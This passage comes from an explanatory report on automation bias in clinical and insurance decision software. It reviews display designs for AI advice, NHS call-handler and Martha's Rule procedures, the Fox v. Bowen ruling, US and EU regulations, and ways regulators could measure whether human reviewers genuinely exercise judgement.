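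| Step-by-step reasoning, Spitzer and colleagues | Followed 30%, against 25% to 31% with a bare diagnosis | Followed 91% to 94%, against 81% to 90% | About 190 words to read, against 63 | 101 US radiologists, cases with scans |
| Citations that seem supportive, Chanda and colleagues | Kept 35% of right answers, against 92% | Corrected 77% of wrong answers, against 34% | Not reported | 46 dermatology physicians, written questions |
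| Traffic light and accuracy figure, Qazi and colleagues | Not separated; 7.6 points better overall | Not separated | A few seconds to read; same session length | 72 physicians in Pakistan, written cases |
| Withheld predictions, Jabbour and colleagues | 55% of decisions correct, against 50% | Not measured separately | Not reported | 259 US hospital clinicians, written cases |

The tasks and comparisons differ, so these results are not a ranking of the designs. The traffic light had the best result in trials where clinicians faced planted errors, but that result comes from one small trial.

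### On a ward and on the telephone

None of these experiments tested a design with call handlers, or with ward nurses during a shift. The nurse practitioners in Jabbour's study come closest, but they diagnose and prescribe, which most ward nurses do not. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes another experiment that included advanced practice providers, a category that covers nurse practitioners. Its 35 participants worked through 12 written emergency cases, some with AI information alone and some with a recommendation as well.

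On a ward, the most useful design to try is probably one that asks nurses for their own judgement before showing them the software's recommendation. It suits judgements nurses already make, such as how ill a patient is, and nurses often have information that the software lacks. If this took 30 seconds for each of 40 recommendations in a shift, it would add 20 minutes. A hospital could reduce that by asking only about decisions the nurse has the power to change.

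The nurse's first answer would also give the hospital a record of what the nurse thought before seeing the score. The hospital could then distinguish nurses who believed the software from those who doubted it but followed it anyway. The record would have little value if managers used it to find and criticise people who disagreed with the software.

Deciding before seeing the advice suits call handlers less well. Someone with a few weeks' training has no clinical diagnosis to record, and triage software works towards a disposition question by question, so there may be no clear point at which to record a judgement before the advice begins. There may also be no such point with an assistant that makes suggestions during a live consultation, like the one Cusacovich and colleagues tested. A more realistic version for call handlers, which would need testing, is to ask one question before the disposition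 appears: "Did the caller say anything that these questions didn't cover?"

Step-by-step reasoning would also be hard to use on a call, because the handler would have to read it while listening to the caller. A traffic light is quicker to read, but a handler who sees a red light would need a clinician to take over. The handler would also need a clinician when the software withholds advice, because "The model defers to you" is little help to someone without clinical training, and the handler may pass the apparent reassurance on to the caller. Software that withholds a disposition should therefore transfer the call automatically. If a handler already doubts the disposition but has to follow it, none of these displays will change the outcome.

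The nearest evidence on patients concerns how they want doctors to use AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 489 and 570 people in Germany imagined visits to an eye doctor. They trusted the doctor's decisions less when an AI had suggested a diagnosis than when it had only analysed or marked up the images. In the second experiment, that difference disappeared if the doctor had first examined the images independently. People's willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly in either experiment.

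Those participants knew how the doctor had used the AI. The daughter who rings about her father's swollen ankles would not see an orange light on the ward's screen, so she would not know the prediction was uncertain unless the hospital told her. The contact centre's screen could show the call handler the date of the prediction and the symptoms that should prompt a new assessment, with wording to read to the daughter. The laypeople in Buçinca's study followed wrong suggestions less often when the design made them pause, but they were choosing ingredients and were not worrying about a sick relative.

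## Which working rules and laws protect human judgement?

A call handler who doubts the software but has to follow it needs a rule that allows a different decision, and a manager who will not mark them down for using it. A better screen does little to help. Most of the working rules that could provide this protection have no outcome data. The main exception is Martha's Rule, which lets patients, families and staff in English hospitals call in a second team.

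### Leaving the script

NHS 111 handlers may already rephrase questions and pass complex calls to a clinician. NHS England explained in its letter about Drew Greaves-Pimblett that the transfer rule is part of the licence every service must accept before using NHS Pathways. Handlers must be able to reach a clinician immediately during a live call, so a service that leaves them queuing is breaching its licence.

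The letter gives no figures on how often handlers ask for a clinician, how long they wait or what happens to the patients. Hannah Royle's second handler reached an adviser, who told him to ask more questions. A transfer may therefore protect the patient only if the clinician takes over the decision. The closest outcome data come from the audio chatbot trial, in which patients were more satisfied when nurses took over uncertain answers, though the software failed to flag some uncertain answers.

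Some NHS rules deliberately leave less to judgement. In extra training on resuscitation, call handlers learn to start CPR instructions whenever they are unsure that a patient is breathing normally. NHS England justifies this with studies indicating that CPR is unlikely to harm someone whose heart has not stopped. A fixed rule makes sense when one mistake is nearly harmless and the opposite mistake can be fatal. Handlers need more freedom when both mistakes can cause serious harm, or when a caller mentions something the script does not cover.

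### Targets, reasons and audits

Staff are unlikely to use a permission if doing so lowers their performance figures. An employer that wants independent judgement should therefore avoid targets for agreeing with a tool, such as naviHealth's 1% margin. It can still track how long patients stay, provided the figure does not affect the appraisals of the staff who make the decisions. The evidence that targets distort decisions comes from documents, staff accounts and an old court case rather than from experimental trials.

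Many systems prompt staff for a written reason only when they override the software, which makes agreeing quicker. Prompting for a reason either way would remove that difference. To save time, a hospital could request reasons in a random one in ten cases, selected after the nurse has decided. Staff might still paste in the same phrase every time, and it would take a trial to find out whether writing reasons changes any decisions.

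Hospitals can also monitor how often each person accepts the software's advice and how long they take. Managers can then investigate wide gaps between colleagues, like the one among Goldsmith-Pinkham's radiologists, though a gap does not show who is right. Review times are useful mainly when they are very short, because nobody can read a week of notes in five seconds. A reviewer who takes ten minutes may have been doing something else.

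### Martha's Rule

Martha's Rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13. Under the rule, hospital staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can also request a rapid review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding.

Hospitals recorded 13,481 Martha's Rule calls between September 2024 and March 2026, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026). Families made 72% of them and staff made 14%. About a third of all calls (4,336) concerned acute deterioration, including 60% of staff calls and 29% of families' calls. Of those 4,336 calls, 2,504 led to a transfer or another change in treatment. Many of the remaining calls were about other clinical problems, such as delayed tests, or about poor communication.

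The data also allow a rough comparison with a simple decision support tool. Wards use early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when a patient needs an urgent review. From June 2025, hospitals reported whether the last score before each call about acute deterioration would have triggered one:

| Last score before the call | Calls | Patient transferred | Treatment changed without a transfer | Advice only |
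|---|---|---|---|---|
| High enough to trigger a review | 439 | 90 | 270 | 79 |
| Too low to trigger a review | 1,816 | 254 | 994 | 568 |

In 1,248 cases, somebody reported concerns about a patient whose score was too low to trigger a review, and the patient's care changed. If the ward had waited for the score, it could have made an omission error in each case. NHS England concludes that the rule is finding patients the score would have missed.

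That is probably true of some patients, but the figures cannot show how many. Without the call, ward staff might still have acted an hour later, and a change in treatment does not always help. The table also leaves out calls that did not concern acute deterioration, so it does not measure false alarms. NHS England warns against using the data to compare ways of raising the alarm.

Martha’s Rule is being expanded before the national study of its effects is complete. Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by July 2026 and a plan to cover every accident and emergency department by March 2028. A pilot in seven hospital trusts needed no extra clinical staff, but it received only 69 calls in about six months. Hill Dickinson's *The implementation of Martha’s Rule* reports that the government has also committed to extending the rule to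 maternity care. NIHR's *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation* describes the three-year national study, which began in July 2026 and will examine patient outcomes, workload and unintended consequences.

Martha's Rule gives staff a way around a superior who insists on following the software. Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids after a sepsis alert, depended on a doctor overhearing the argument. On an English ward with the rule, a nurse in his position could call another team. The daughter whose father has swollen ankles could not use the rule because he has already gone home. A hospital could give recently discharged patients the team's telephone number, but it would need staff who could assess them over the phone.

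### Fox v. Bowen

American courts were dealing with mechanical decisions about nursing home care long before nH Predict. In Connecticut in the 1970s and 1980s, the contractors that ran Medicare used rules of thumb to deny payment for physical therapy. They generally allowed no more than two weeks and stopped paying once a patient could walk 50 feet with supervision.

Cabranes (1987), in *Fox v. Bowen*, ruled that these practices broke Medicare's regulations and denied patients due process. Every patient was entitled to an individual assessment. Anyone who refused to cover therapy ordered by the attending physician had to give the specific reasons why Medicare did not cover it. Cabranes ruled out refusals based on a blanket rule, but he did not find that most of the patients should have won.

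Cabranes wrote that patients respond to therapy so differently that the experience of other patients is a poor basis for predicting what one patient will need. This finding applies almost directly to software that predicts recovery times. Its predictions still come from other people's stays, although an insurer could point out that modern ones account for the patient's age, illnesses and abilities, which a two-week limit does not. They also can't reflect how the patient is doing on day 16 unless someone checks.

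The case also shows that people can produce a familiar pattern of refusals without an algorithm. About 98% of the contractors' initial decisions between 1977 and 1979 were denials, and patients appealed only 2.4% of all decisions. In one group of 292 appealed therapy denials, 82% were eventually reversed.

Nursing homes also had a target. They made the first decision on coverage, and Medicare normally protected them from the cost of honest mistakes. A home lost that protection if the contractor later rejected more than 5% of the days the home had approved. Contractors rarely checked refusals unless the patient complained, so refusing care was less risky for the home than approving it. Some homes therefore refused care whenever they were in doubt.

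Cabranes never decided whether the 5% target was lawful, because the government had abolished it before he ruled. The injunction therefore bans rules of thumb but not targets that push people towards the same answer. It covered nursing homes and traditional Medicare's contractors in Connecticut, not private insurers across the country. Its influence has lasted, though, and the Center for Medicare Advocacy cites it in an account of how Medicare and a contractor stopped refusing care to patients who were not improving.

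### The Medicare Advantage rule

Private Medicare Advantage insurers have had a similar duty since January 2024. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services explained it in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but may not stop paying based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care. If the patient makes a fast-track appeal, the insurer must prove that stopping payment is correct and explain why in detail.

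The rule would forbid an automatic cut-off on day 17. It would allow an insurer to predict 17 days, send someone to reassess the patient on day 16 and stop paying the next day, provided the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. That is reasonable if the reassessment is genuine, but CMS's answers on algorithms do not set a minimum time for it or address performance targets for the person who does it.

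Ziegler (2026) argues in *AI-Generated Denials* that the rule focuses too much on procedure before the decision and lacks means of enforcement. She opens with Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the nH Predict lawsuit, who could not eat solid food, say more than a few words or walk unaided. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth refused to keep paying for her nursing home on 28 December 2023, ten days after she arrived, and rejected her appeal within a day. She went home on 3 January, and a fall three days later caused a severe brain bleed.

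UnitedHealth sent that refusal four days before the new rule applied, so the case is not evidence that the rule fails. It shows why appeals alone may not protect a patient who can barely speak. Ziegler wants insurers to disclose more data about denials and write more specific refusal letters, and the government to help people appeal.

Insurers can meet the wording of the rule without revealing much about how they work. In a June 2026 policy, the insurer Arkansas Health & Wellness says it bases decisions on the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes, which are almost exactly the terms CMS uses. An inspector could not tell from the policy alone whether anyone had opened the notes.

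### State laws

California passed the best-known state law on the subject, SB 1120, in 2024. Other states have followed with different wording:

| State | In force since | Main rule for insurers' reviews |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 1120) | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity; only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide |
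| Texas (SB 815) | September 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make a denial, "wholly or partly" |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | July 2026 | A medical director must review each denial individually and use independent judgement |

The Texas wording looks strictest, since a physician who signs whatever the software suggests has arguably let it make part of the decision. An insurer could reply that the software only advised and the physician made the whole decision. Arizona's law addresses the problem more directly by requiring independent judgement, but a regulator still needs a way to tell whether the physician exercised that judgement or just signed what the software suggested.

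California's law also forbids software from basing its decision solely on data about a group, and lets state regulators inspect the tools. None of these laws would have helped Gary Bent or Carol Clemens much, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. High-risk systems include software that sorts emergency calls or triages emergency patients.

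Awareness is the weakest of these protections, since even the physicians trained in AI in Pakistan did worse with faulty advice. Article 26 may matter more to staff who doubt the machine, because it requires organisations that use these systems to give the people overseeing them the necessary competence, training and authority. A contact centre that penalised handlers whenever they departed from the software would struggle to argue that its handlers had that authority.

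These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI embedded in products has until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before the duties began. Those standards could specify how to test whether oversight works. The Act would not govern England's 111 service, which is outside the EU.

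### The FDA's 2026 guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software for clinicians is exempt if it meets four criteria. The fourth, which concerns automation bias most directly, is that the clinician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software.

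The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria with a revised version on 6 January 2026 (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It did not seek public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. In the revised guidance, the FDA warns that clinicians may rely too much on software, especially when time is short.

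Lawyers disagree about what this means for urgent decisions. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* states that software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device. National Law Review points out that the FDA removed most of the wording that automatically put such software in that category and will now weigh urgency under the fourth criterion. One sentence stating the old position remains, possibly by oversight. A company with a sepsis alert could therefore have trouble working out whether the alert is a regulated device.

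According to CITI Program, software that gives advice directly to patients or their carers counts as a device. The exemption for software used by professionals depends on what it lets them review, not on what they actually review during a busy shift. The physicians in Chanda's experiment could read the AI's sources and still replaced some of their correct answers with its wrong ones. The FDA's test also concerns only the product, so a hospital could buy software that shows a clear explanation on every screen but give its nurses no time to read it.

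### Signing without judging

Many of these laws rely on a person to make the final decision, but that person can meet the requirement without exercising any judgement. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine procedures and applied only after treatment. Ziegler notes an ongoing lawsuit in which patients say they were owed a "thorough, individualized physician review".

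A target can have the same effect on someone who has plenty of time. Suppose a reviewer reads all of a patient's notes and thinks the case could go either way. If approving five more days would spoil their monthly figures, the reviewer has a reason to refuse, and the file will still show a full review by a qualified person, with a proper explanation. The Connecticut nursing homes that refused doubtful cases were also making their own decisions.

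In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the requirement makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts blame from the agency that bought the tool to the employee who used it. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before a public review of both.

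In the experiments, clinicians who were free to reject the advice still accepted a good deal of it that was wrong, which supports the first part of this argument. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County are evidence against it, since they made up for many faulty scores. Oversight seems to work in some jobs and fail in others, which is a reason to test it in each one.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists purposes besides accuracy for keeping a person involved, such as giving reasons and taking responsibility. Someone has to be able to hear that a patient's ankles have swollen since the software calculated his score. Removing human reviewers because they are often careless would leave every patient in the position of Tammy Dobbs in Arkansas, with nobody to adjust the result.

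Green's remedy also has a drawback. If a hospital had to prove that its oversight worked before using any tool, patients might wait years for one that was better than unaided staff. A regulator could reduce the delay by requiring the strongest evidence where mistakes do the most harm and are hardest to reverse.

### What a regulator could measure

An acceptance rate is easy to collect but does not measure how well a reviewer judges. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each accepts 950. For simplicity, assume that a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation then makes the right decision.

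| | Careful reviewer | Reviewer who rejects almost at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 of 950 | 47 of 950 |
| Right decisions in total | 980 | 906 |

The second reviewer does worse than the software would have done alone, with 950. To tell the two reviewers apart, a regulator needs cases with a known answer. It could mix test cases into the reviewers' ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop them affecting a real patient. The test cases would have to look like the rest, because reviewers might behave differently if they could spot them.

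For insurers, a regulator could also have independent clinicians decide a random sample of denials again. The clinicians should not see the software's prediction or the original decision, because either could sway them as it may have swayed the first reviewer. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points, however many denials the insurer had issued. If each case took 45 minutes, the review would take 300 hours. The sample would include people who never appealed, whom the 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit leaves out.

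Neither test would explain why a reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation. To find that out, a regulator would need to see the reviewer's performance targets, pay and disciplinary record, which the court in the nH Predict case has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over. The regulator could also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's answer. If those views often differ from the software's answer but reviewers rarely override it, the regulator should address the employer's rules before the software.

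A regulator should not turn any of these measures into a quota. Staff who had to override 5% of recommendations could meet the quota by rejecting good advice, like the second reviewer in the table.
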